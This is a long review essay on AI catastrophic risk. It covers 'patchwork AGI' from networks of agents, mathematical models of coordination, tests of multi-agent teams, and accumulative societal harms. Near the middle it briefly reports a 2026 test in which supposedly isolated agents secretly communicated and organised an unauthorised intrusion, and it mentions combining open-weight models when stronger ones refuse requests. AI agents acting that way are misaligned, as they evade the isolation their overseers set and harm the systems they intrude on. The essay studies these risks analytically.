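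Eric Drexler published an earlier version of this idea in 2019, in a model called Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind summarise it, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each confined to its own task, than from a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues also describe what this would mean for safety.

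In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and delegates parts of it to the others. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

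Such a division of labour needs agents with complementary skills. Agents' skills can differ because of their tools, their training data, or their scaffolding (the software around a model that supplies its instructions and sets the order of its work). Scaffolding that makes an agent better at one kind of task often makes it worse at others, so developers create specialists even when they start from similar models.

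The agents also need a way to find one another and exchange work, which shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent provide. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if connecting a new agent remains expensive, but it could grow faster than the safeguards around it if connecting one costs almost nothing.

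Delegation of this kind already exists in commercial products. R&D World describes Claude Science, an Anthropic product in which a coordinating agent starts specialist sub-agents for individual tasks and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. Claude Science is a small, planned version of the network that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind, and one company controls all of it.

A patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, as agents with new skills join the network. It could also emerge suddenly if the network already had all the necessary skills and someone introduced a better orchestrator, a program that decides which agent should do what. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents might manage without a central orchestrator by borrowing or buying skills from one another. In that case, nobody would have set out to build the AGI, and people might not recognise it at once.

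Human helpers complicate the definition. With enough human help, almost any group of agents can do whatever people can do, and the term loses its meaning. Tomašev and colleagues therefore still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. Helpers also matter for the bottleneck objection, because a person hired for one narrow job could do a step that software cannot.

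The hypothesis concerns a future network and rests mainly on analogies with companies and markets. Its main example, writing a financial report, is dated because a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a programming environment can now do it. A network that became able to cause a catastrophe would also have a decisive capability as a whole, even if each agent in it had only modest ones, so whether the capability looks decisive or modest would depend on whether one examined the network or its members.

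### A model of task skill and coordination skill

A worker can be good at tasks without being good at working with others. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this difference, in which each worker, human or AI, has some task skills and a separate coordination skill. The coordination skill covers communicating well, understanding shared norms and working toward the same goals as others.

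Suppose the tasks are coding and writing. If a team's average skills are $a$ in coding and $b$ in writing, its competence is the harmonic mean

$$L = \frac{2}{1/a + 1/b}$$

which the weaker skill drags down. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5, nearly three times that of any member.

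Team size matters separately. For a team of $m$ workers with average coordination skill $c$, output per worker is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\varphi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

where Imas and colleagues set $\varphi$ to 1.75. The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work more finely, which levels off as the team grows. The last factor weighs what workers gain by building on one another's results against what they lose by splitting their attention among more colleagues.

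When $c$ is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the team grows, so output per worker peaks at a team size of

$$m^* = \frac{\varphi}{1-c} - 1$$

The best team size is 6 at a coordination skill of 0.75, about 16 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. When $c$ exceeds 1, there is no best size, because every extra worker raises the output of the others and a larger team always produces more per head. Imas and colleagues call agents that meet this condition for increasing returns "supercooperative".

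The example also includes coordinators, who score only 1 in both tasks but 0.97 in coordination. Adding one to a team of three coders and three writers raises total output from about 83 to 91. A test of individual task skill would rank the coordinator last. Tests of individual AI agents could similarly miss the skill that matters most in a large group, and agents with modest task skills could become very productive together if their coordination improved.

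Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so averaging their skills changes nothing, and they can gain only by dividing the work and coordinating well. A team of different specialists can also gain from complementary skills. Copies may coordinate better than people, because they can hand over their complete working state without summarising it, while people inevitably lose detail when they pass work on.

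Imas and colleagues admit the formula in their example is somewhat ad hoc, and they leave open whether AI will ever pass the threshold of 1. They think current models coordinate fairly poorly. By output they mean ordinary economic production, and a very large and efficient company is not in itself a catastrophe.

### Roles that nobody assigns

Imas and colleagues describe how an existing team performs. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, by Puelma Touzel (2026), is about how agents might come to divide roles without a manager.

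In this model, agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go ahead or hold back. If both go ahead, they get in each other's way and each loses 1. If both hold back, each gains 3. If only one goes ahead, it gains 6 and the other gains 2, an average of 4. Agents that can't tell who should lead average only 2.5 in equilibrium, so they would do better with roles they could recognise.

Each agent carries a record of its past behaviour, which the others can read imperfectly. An agent that has often gone ahead is likely to do so again when it meets one that has often held back, and this strengthens both records. Puelma Touzel calls the strength of this feedback the loop gain, which is a product of four factors:

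$$\Lambda = \text{persistence of records} \times \text{agent capacity} \times \text{clarity of signals} \times \text{strength of conventions}$$

Small differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1 and grow into lasting roles if it is above 1. This growth resembles audio feedback, where a microphone too close to its loudspeaker turns a faint noise into a howl.

Suppose the gain is 0.6. If the platform changes how it pairs agents, so that those most inclined to lead meet those least inclined to, the gain can double to 1.2. Roles then form even though no agent has improved, and tests of individual agents would not reveal the change. If the agents are too poor at reading signals, the gain stays below 1 even with the best pairing and roles do not form, so better coordination can make up for weak agents only up to a point.

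A population can have many kinds of role, each of which appears when the gain passes its own threshold. If the conventions behind the roles differ in strength, the roles appear one after another as the gain rises. If the conventions are equally strong, all the roles appear together in what Puelma Touzel calls an avalanche. This is a possible mechanism for both the gradual and the sudden emergence that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

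The result depends on the chosen game, in which agents do better by taking different roles than by doing the same thing, and it was derived mathematically rather than from tests of language models. Stable roles also fall far short of general intelligence, and a planner and a reviewer that keep to their roles can still produce bad work.

### Tests of real agent teams

Real teams of AI agents have a mixed record. The largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 set-ups on six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and amount of computation, and only the models and the way the agents worked together varied.

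Teams of agents performed anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent. The 81% improvement came on financial analysis, where a central coordinator could split the work into separate parts. On web browsing, agents that communicated directly with one another did 9% better than one agent. On a planning task where each decision depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

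Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors about 17-fold, while teams with a central coordinator that checked the work amplified them about fourfold. These figures are rough guides, since the statistical model behind them explains less than 40% of the variation in results. The model was much better at picking the best arrangement for a new task, succeeding 87% of the time.

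Teams of agents often look better than they are in comparisons that let them use more computation than a single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example using data from 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single attempt by one model was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote over five independent attempts was right 74.7% of the time. The improvement came from making more attempts, and discussion reduced it.

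Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies for this problem. On average, the teams scored about 4 percentage points lower than single models that could also make several attempts or use a similar budget. The teams' average was lower in eight of the studies and higher in one.

Other 2026 papers report similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, single agents from three model families matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked inferences, when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, a team using two to three times as much computation only matched one agent. In *CooperBench*, cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload.

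Training agents to cooperate can improve their results as a team. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025), a team of agents trained this way passed about 75% of the tests on a coding task with divided roles and beat a single model with an equal budget. This is one favourable result against many unfavourable ones, but most of the other teams were not trained to cooperate.

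Anthropic used far more agents in its search for new enzymes. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's statement that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system's layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes, but the new system's function was still unknown in early October.

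The finding's novelty is disputed. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' conversations.

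Even if the agents made the discovery without help, it would be weak evidence that a team can do what its members cannot, because a database search divides easily into parts that need little discussion. The clearest gain is in speed. The 950 agents took 21 hours, so one agent working at the same pace would have needed about 20,000 hours, or more than two years. Finding out whether cooperation added anything else would require repeating the search with 950 agents that never communicated.

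Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 security test in which hundreds of supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and organised an unauthorised intrusion.

### Do coordination costs cancel the gains?

These results support the objection that agents lose as much by coordinating as they gain by working together. Each agent must compress its information into messages, the others must use part of their budget to read them, and one agent's mistake can mislead the rest.

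Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how discussion can make a good team worse. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If 60% are right at the start, 66% are right after one round. But if 90% are right at the start, the share falls to 84%. In general, with a chance $r$ of correcting a wrong agent and a chance $w$ of misleading a right one, accuracy moves towards

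$$p^* = \frac{r}{r + w}$$

which is 75% in this case. A team that starts above this level loses by talking. This may be part of the reason why Kim and colleagues found that teams helped least where single agents were already doing well.

The objection is largely right for tasks that one agent can do with the information it has, but it is much weaker when agents hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if everything relevant is already in the material all agents share, discussion cannot add information about the answer. Extra discussion can still help an imperfect reasoner, but so can extra thinking by one agent. Most comparisons give every agent the same material, so they test teams where communication helps least.

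When information is divided among the members of a team, the team may be able to do things that none of them can do alone. Suppose three agents each hold a private number, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. This is the same pattern as in Spera's theorem, with pieces of information in place of capabilities.

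Current agents do not always exploit this advantage. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave the members of a debating team different parts of the evidence, the team scored worse than random guessing among four options. The experiment used only one model, an open-weight one that was not among the strongest available, but the result shows that dividing the evidence is not enough unless the agents also share what they know and understand what they receive.

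Comparing a team with a single agent on equal computation is also not always the right way to judge danger, because it only shows which uses the computation better. An attacker short of time may choose a wasteful team that finishes overnight over an efficient agent that takes two years. The losses from coordination also vary with how a team is organized. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a central coordinator greatly reduced the spread of errors. But nobody has yet shown that large teams can avoid these losses on tasks where every step depends on the last, and many serious projects contain such tasks.

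### Could one strong model make the patchwork unnecessary?

Another objection is that one general model will soon do everything a network of specialists could do, and do it better. This objection has become more persuasive since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. By May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview was managing cyber tasks of eight hours or more.

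In a September 2026 interview reported by Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by leading AI systems to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents that can work well for a long time. OpenAI's researchers also find that agents trained together tend to settle into working separately. Brown's estimate is informal, but he works on such systems, and his figure fits the controlled comparisons.

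Tomašev and colleagues reply that the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the strongest model became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. On this view, a network of varied agents will grow because people want cheap services, whether or not one model could do all the work. This is a reason to expect many agents, but a weaker reason to expect the network to surpass the strongest model, because someone with a rare and valuable task can afford to use that model instead.

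Differences in access are a better reason to take the patchwork seriously. No model, however intelligent, can use data, accounts or laboratory equipment it cannot access. Copies of the same strong model may have different permissions in different organisations, and Spera's theorem applies to them as much as to weak specialists. People might also try to combine weaker open-weight models if the developers of the strongest models refuse their requests, as long as the weaker models are good enough to cooperate.

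A stronger AI model may also be a better team member. In Imas and colleagues' model of teams, raising task skill increases the output of a team of any size, while raising coordination skill makes larger teams worthwhile. If general progress improves both skills, single agents and teams will advance together. Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold applies to particular tasks, so a better AI model leaves fewer tasks on which a team could help, though the hardest ones remain.

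## How separate harms can weaken a society

A cyberattack, mass layoffs and widespread false news can have unrelated causes and still combine if each leaves a country less able to deal with the others. Kasirzadeh and Bales both discuss this kind of cumulative risk.

### From a disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh's systems analysis follows a disturbance through society in four stages. Researchers have used the same approach to study financial shocks and climate tipping points.

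A widespread failure can start with a small disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model. Programs that rely on the model's output then fail too, much as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.

In the third stage, the effects grow as they spread. Kasirzadeh distinguishes error cascades, where each system builds on the flawed output of the one before, from feedback loops, where a disturbance returns to its starting point and circulates again. If one bank's software passes a wrong price estimate to another bank, that is an error cascade. If the second bank then sells, and its sales push down the prices that the first bank's software reads, the two banks are in a feedback loop.

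In the last stage, the system reaches a threshold where a small further push changes its whole condition. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

She applies the framework to the economy, politics and the military. In one political feedback loop, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. In the economy, the gains from automation go mostly to people who can already afford to adapt, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. Military uses of AI affect the direction of research and the rivalry between states.

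In Kasirzadeh's account, each AI system disrupts only some institutions, and the disruptions spread along some paths and not others. They become dangerous because society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. In the usual story, by contrast, a superintelligence can reach every part of society at once.

The four stages fit power grids well, because engineers can measure what each line carries and work out when it will fail. Nobody has comparable figures for a whole society. Trust in government, for example, has no agreed unit, and nobody knows how much of it a week-long blackout would destroy. Systems analysis can therefore help researchers decide what to look for, but it doesn't establish that societies have thresholds like a grid's. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and test them against historical data.

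### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040 in this story, AI assistants keep people company and help them make decisions, and household objects such as mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves in case they are being watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more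 than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets already destabilised by manipulation, and riots follow. The repair effort falters because people no longer believe what they read, which makes them hard to organise. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making serious errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

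A thought experiment like this can show that a hypothesis is coherent and suggest links to investigate, such as whether distrust slows the repair of a power grid. It can't show that the links are strong or the outcome likely. If the sequence needs eight links and each has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 6% chance of happening. Other sequences could end just as badly, so a low probability for this one is only weak evidence against the general hypothesis.

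Predictions about the social effects of AI also have a poor record. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what 2026 might look like. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social impact didn't even get the overall direction right, as he has conceded. Kasirzadeh's story looks much further ahead and is mostly about social impact.

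The trigger is also too large to test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier manipulation, surveillance and unemployment contributed. A better test would keep the weakened society and make the trigger something countries routinely survive today, such as a regional power cut or the failure of a mid-sized bank. The pathogens from the small laboratories play no part in the collapse.

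### Bales's assumptions and his list of harms

Bales doesn't tell a single story. He starts with three assumptions about the coming decades, which rule out the more familiar routes to disaster.

He assumes that the world stays multipolar, which means that no government, company or AI can defy everyone else with impunity. The world was multipolar by this standard even after the Cold War, because other countries could still check American power. He also assumes that change is fast enough for people to adapt badly and suffer, but slow enough that they can still engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools. Finally, he assumes that no AI agent is insatiable, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. Military drones and AI chief executives may well exist, but they pursue limited goals by recognisable means.

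These are starting conditions, and Bales allows that a crisis could later overturn them. He doesn't argue that they are true, so his conclusions depend on them. If AI transformed society within weeks, a slow build-up of harms might not have time to matter.

The first of his claims, HARMS, is that AI will cause harm in several distinct ways. He discusses seven:

- cyberattacks
- surveillance, including software that infers private facts from public data
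- disinformation
- the spread of weapons, especially biological ones
- accidents
- unemployment and lower wages
- the concentration of wealth and power

Some of these harms could get worse even if AI is more reliable than the people it replaces, because one program can make the same mistake in every office at once, while clerks make their mistakes separately.

HARMS is the easiest of Bales's claims to accept because only some of these harms have to occur, and the evidence for it has since become stronger. In February 2025 he called language models' cyber skills rudimentary, but AISI's tests in 2026 show that they no longer are.

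The number of harms depends on how they are divided. Bales notes that one could split disinformation into Monday's and Tuesday's, and he requires only that the division be natural and useful. The division matters because if someone splits one harm in two, the halves will seem to interact as if they were separate harms. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) mention an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which didn't fit cleanly into any one category.

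### What it means for harms to interact

Bales's second claim, INTERACTION, is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. If $H$ is the harm that a set of factors causes, the claim is

$$H(1, 2, \dots, n) \gg H(1) + H(2) + \dots + H(n)$$

where $\gg$ means "is much greater than".

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the expected total loss always equals the sum of the expected losses in each area, even when the areas affect one another, but each loss has to be measured with the others present. Suppose a cyberattack costs hospitals £10 million in a normal month and £25 million during an epidemic, while the epidemic costs £100 million if the computers work and £120 million if they don't. Together they cost £145 million, the sum of the two higher figures. Separate studies of the two would have predicted £110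 million, and INTERACTION is about the £35 million difference.

Harms can also coincide without affecting one another. Suppose a hospital network and a bank each suffer a serious failure on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both happen on the same day about once in 27 years. If both organisations rely on the same AI model and every failure comes from a flaw in it, they fail together three or four times a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. The country is worse off only if two failures on one day do more than twice the damage of one, perhaps because both need the same emergency engineers. Sienicki and Sienicki separate common causes from harms that spread. The distinction matters because using different models would help against a common flaw but do little to stop a bank failure from spreading.

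Bales also describes feedback loops. For example, disinformation might disrupt society enough to raise unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more open to disinformation. Such a loop is most worrying when it weakens slowly. If each round does half as much damage as the last, the total is twice the damage of the first round. If each does 90% as much, the total is ten times the first, and if the damage doesn't shrink at all, the total has no limit. The severity of a loop therefore depends on howquickly the damage shrinks, which nobody has measured for this case.

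### Four ways to weaken a society's response

Seven harms form 21 pairs, and arguing for an interaction in each pair would be laborious. Bales proposes a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to problems and so make every other harm more damaging. He then only has to show that a harm reduces this capacity. He describes four ways this could happen.

AI could break the social contract by increasing unemployment and inequality. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite to escape relative poverty and share the elite's power. Many fail and conclude that they can succeed only by overthrowing the system. They find support among the alienated majority, and the resulting conflict leaves the state less able to govern. This argument depends on AI increasing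 inequality for a long time. Bales accepts that higher productivity and new kinds of work might make up for the jobs AI takes over, though he thinks a painful transition could come first.

The second route, exhaustion, is the best supported of the four, because people and money used for one emergency are unavailable for another. During the Covid pandemic, Britain's health service had little spare capacity at peak times. Frequent AI-enabled attacks could similarly tie up police, engineers and hospitals. Repeated disasters can also cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions work less and less well. But the exhaustion may not last, since a country can train more engineers after a bad year and may end up better prepared than before.

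Wealth could also protect the people with the most power to act from these harms. The closure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and a gated community keeps out some of the violence from social conflict. Elites may then notice the damage late and have little reason to repair it. This seems plausible for unemployment and failing public services, but less so for a pandemic or a banking collapse, which would also reach the rich.

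Bales's last route is the decline of public knowledge. Disinformation leads some people to believe falsehoods and others to distrust reliable sources, while rapid change makes it hard for anyone to stay informed. A society that can't agree on what is happening will struggle to agree on a response. Bales cites studies in which text from language models was roughly as persuasive as text written by people.

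The effects outside the laboratory have been smaller than many feared. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns had probably done little to change election results by early 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in their guide, list election manipulation among the widely predicted AI risks that had not materialised. They also expect that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their work, argues that their predictions about persuasion and forecasting have already failed or soon will. But people can lose trust in general even if nobody wins an election by deceit. They may start doubting genuine recordings simply because they know fakes are easy to make.

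### A small model of damage and recovery

Simple arithmetic shows what Bales's mechanism could do. Let $D_t$ be the accumulated damage to a society in year $t$, measured in arbitrary points. New harms add $h$ points each year, and society repairs a share $r_t$ of the existing damage, so that

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + h - r_t D_t, \qquad r_t = r_0 - k D_t$$

In the second equation, damage weakens society by slowing repair. The repair rate is $r_0$ when there is no damage, and each point of damage lowers it by $k$ until it reaches zero. In this example, $r_0$ is 50%, $k$ is one percentage point, and up to four harms each add two points of damage a year.

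| Harms | New damage per year | Sum of what each would do alone | Damage when they act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.4 | levels off at 4.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.8 | levels off at 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 13.2 | levels off at 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 17.5 | grows without limit |

With two harms the interaction is barely noticeable, and with four it is overwhelming, although the fourth harm is no worse than the others. The reason lies in the yearly repairs, which are $(r_0 - kD)D$. They increase at first, because there is more to repair, and then decrease, because the rate of repair is falling. Their maximum is

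$$\frac{r_0^2}{4k} = \frac{0.5^2}{4 \times 0.01} = 6.25$$

points a year. Three harms add less than this, and four add more.

The society with four harms starts with no damage and reaches 21 points after five years, 30 after ten, 43 after fifteen and 80 after twenty. The yearly increase shrinks for the first eight years, so the damage seems at first to be levelling off.

The model also reproduces Kasirzadeh's trigger. A society with two harms settles at 10 points of damage and recovers from any single shock that leaves it below 40. Above 40, damage grows by itself. With three harms, the society settles at 20 points and the threshold drops to 30. The third harm therefore raises yearly damage by only half but reduces the shock needed to cross the threshold from 30 points to 10.

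Small changes in the other direction have just as large an effect. Damage from the four harms levels off at 20 if each point of damage lowers the repair rate by half a percentage point instead of a whole one, or if an undamaged society repairs 60% of damage a year instead of 50%.

All these numbers are invented, and a real society has more than one kind of damage. But in a real society too, the same harms can be either tolerable or ruinous, depending on how fast it recovers and how much the damage slows its recovery. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where AI assistance can replace exploration, which slows the growth of people's capacity to adapt. If that capacity falls below a minimum, it declines towards zero, even though the model still has a stable high level. Current performance is a poor guide to whether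 this has happened, because the loss matters only when conditions change.

The result depends most on the assumption that damage slows recovery. If damage instead provokes a stronger response, $k$ changes sign. If the repair rate rises by one percentage point for each point of damage, one harm alone levels off at about 3.7 points and all four together at just under 13, less than the roughly 15 points their separate effects add up to.

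### Harms that offset one another

Bales's example of such a response is that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation of AI, which would then reduce other harms. He also accepts that AI could increase the state's capacity if governments integrated it into infrastructure and public services, and that it might help defenders detect phishing, disinformation and weaknesses in their computer systems.

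Bales mentions this in footnotes and sets it aside, because he wants to explore scenarios in which things go badly wrong and expects harmful effects to dominate in those. He compares his approach to NASA's practice of studying how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it weakens the support for INTERACTION. Anyone who looks only at futures where the harmful interactions outweigh the helpful ones will find that interactions make things worse. Bales acknowledges that a full evaluation would require asking whether the benefits of AI prevent the harms, and says he lacks the space for it.

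Extra state capacity may also cause problems. The systems that let a government respond quickly to an epidemic could also let it track its opponents. In one of the pathways to catastrophe that Bales sketches later, the danger comes from states that AI has made stronger.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related objection, arguing that in Kasirzadeh's scenario all the feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past resistance to new technology suggests that people would push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters' union demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Institutions also differ, so the same technology need not weaken every society in the same way. The European Union's labour protections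 may soften the shock of lost jobs, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI.

The objection is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk has a zigzag line for local recoveries, and she describes a point beyond which negative feedback, which dampens disturbances, can no longer contain them. But Jedlička is right about her story of 2040, in which people and companies do resist but only make things worse. Citizens who object to surveillance are put under more of it, and companies block the taxes that would have paid for a basic income.

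Public resistance can also make the damage worse. Jedlička expects that conflict between people who depend on AI and people who lose from it could become one of the largest disruptions. A strike that ends in new labour rules helps a society recover, but a campaign of sabotage harms it further. The outcome probably depends on whether institutions can still turn protest into reform, an ability that Bales expects AI to erode.

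### The case for adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that societies can adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In their view, benefits and harms come from the way people use AI, and a new capability affects society only after a long chain of decisions, each of which is a chance to intervene.

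Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, which also shows how modest capabilities can combine. An attacker scans social media, picks a target, writes a personal message and uses the stolen password. The first three tasks aren't malicious in themselves, and a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. These have improved over decades of attacks by people, and defenders can strengthen them with AI. Google, for instance, uses language models to look for flaws in open-source software.

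Their general strategy is resilience, and they sort the measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to act, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. The fourth would spread power through open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They think the first three groups make sense whatever AI turns out to be, but admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

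Narayanan and Kapoor, whose work critics of catastrophic scenarios often cite, take accumulating harm seriously. They write that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as inequality, mass job losses in some occupations, lost trust and democratic decline become far more important than the catastrophic ones. They relate this shift in focus to Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk, but they differ from her in two ways. Her account still depends a good deal on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry about ordinary businesses pursuing their interests. They also consider such risks "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious". They say little to support the claim that the risks are unlikely to be existential, but in calling them extremely serious they concede most of what Bales claims under HARMS.

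In the model, resilience raises $r_0$ and lowers $k$, and either change can stabilize damage that would otherwise run away. But resilience measures depend on a free press, a competent government and a reasonable level of trust to repair damage, and all four of Bales's routes would wear these down. Resilience is therefore easiest to build before the harms accumulate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend acting early, but they also describe how slowly regulators responded to social media, where even researchers can't agree on which harms the platforms caused. Diffuse harms from AI are likely to raise the same problem.

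They are also optimistic that tools for finding software flaws favour defenders. The cyber tests of 2026 don't show whether this is true, because they mostly measured attacks on networks that nobody was defending. Wider access to AI would reduce the chance that one flawed model brings down many services at once, but it would also equip more attackers.

### How much has anyone measured?

Very little published work seems to measure how harms from AI affect one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) says that research on systemic risks from interacting AI systems is only beginning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models each risk separately but notes that real risks are connected and could form a polycrisis. In its example, a race to develop AI leads to geopolitical tension, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI to attack another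 country's autonomous weapons.

In *Expert Assessment* (2025), specialists on the environmental effects of AI warn that a failure could spread quickly through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and transport. They also expect a slower loss of resilience as farmers come to depend on a single technology and local knowledge disappears. One expert on food and water said that "resilience is bolstered by diversification". These are informed opinions about how harm could occur, and the specialists don't estimate how large the effects would be.

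Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than a thousand cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. A list of separate incidents can support HARMS, but it doesn't show whether one incident made the next one worse. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the database relies on news reports, so it over-represents whatever journalists find interesting.

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki wrote that a proper assessment would require a definition of each disturbance, a common measure of loss, and evidence about how the areas depend on one another and what might contain the damage. They provide none of these, and they say they haven't established that compound failure is more likely than direct damage from a single event.

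The most important number is $k$, the amount by which damage slows recovery. Researchers could start estimating it without waiting for a disaster on the scale of the one Kasirzadeh describes. They could compare how long similar cyberattacks disrupt full hospitals and hospitals with spare beds, or whether towns restore services more slowly after a second emergency than after the first. Such studies would cover only one or two of Bales's routes, and a hospital is much simpler than a country. But they could show whether $k$ is positive, or whether people who have just been through one emergency handle the next one better.

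## Whether accumulated damage can become catastrophe

In the small model of damage and recovery, four moderate harms cause damage that grows without limit. Real damage could be enormous and still fall short of an existential catastrophe, which has to be permanent. Bales uses the name CATASTROPHE for the claim that interacting harms would cause an existential catastrophe, and he admits that any argument for it is speculative.

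### Collapses that people survived

History is the best reason to doubt that accumulated damage can become catastrophe. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century and many Maya cities emptied in the ninth, but people survived both, and later generations built new states. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as today's. Covid began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The earlier collapses stayed regional, but a modern one could spread as Covid did.

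This reply supports the idea of a wider collapse but does little to show that it would be permanent. Covid itself is an awkward example, since most economies recovered within a few years. A wider collapse would make recovery slower and harder, but not impossible, because a region couldn't get food, machines and teachers from neighbours that had collapsed too.

A collapse is unlikely to be permanent if many groups survive it, because only one of them has to rebuild. Suppose 20 groups survive, and each has a 1% chance per decade of rebuilding an industrial society. The chance that none has rebuilt after a century is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. After five centuries it is about 0.004%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. A shared obstacle, such as a ruined climate or a lack of easily mined fuel, could hold all of them back, but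 Kasirzadeh doesn't argue that there would be one.

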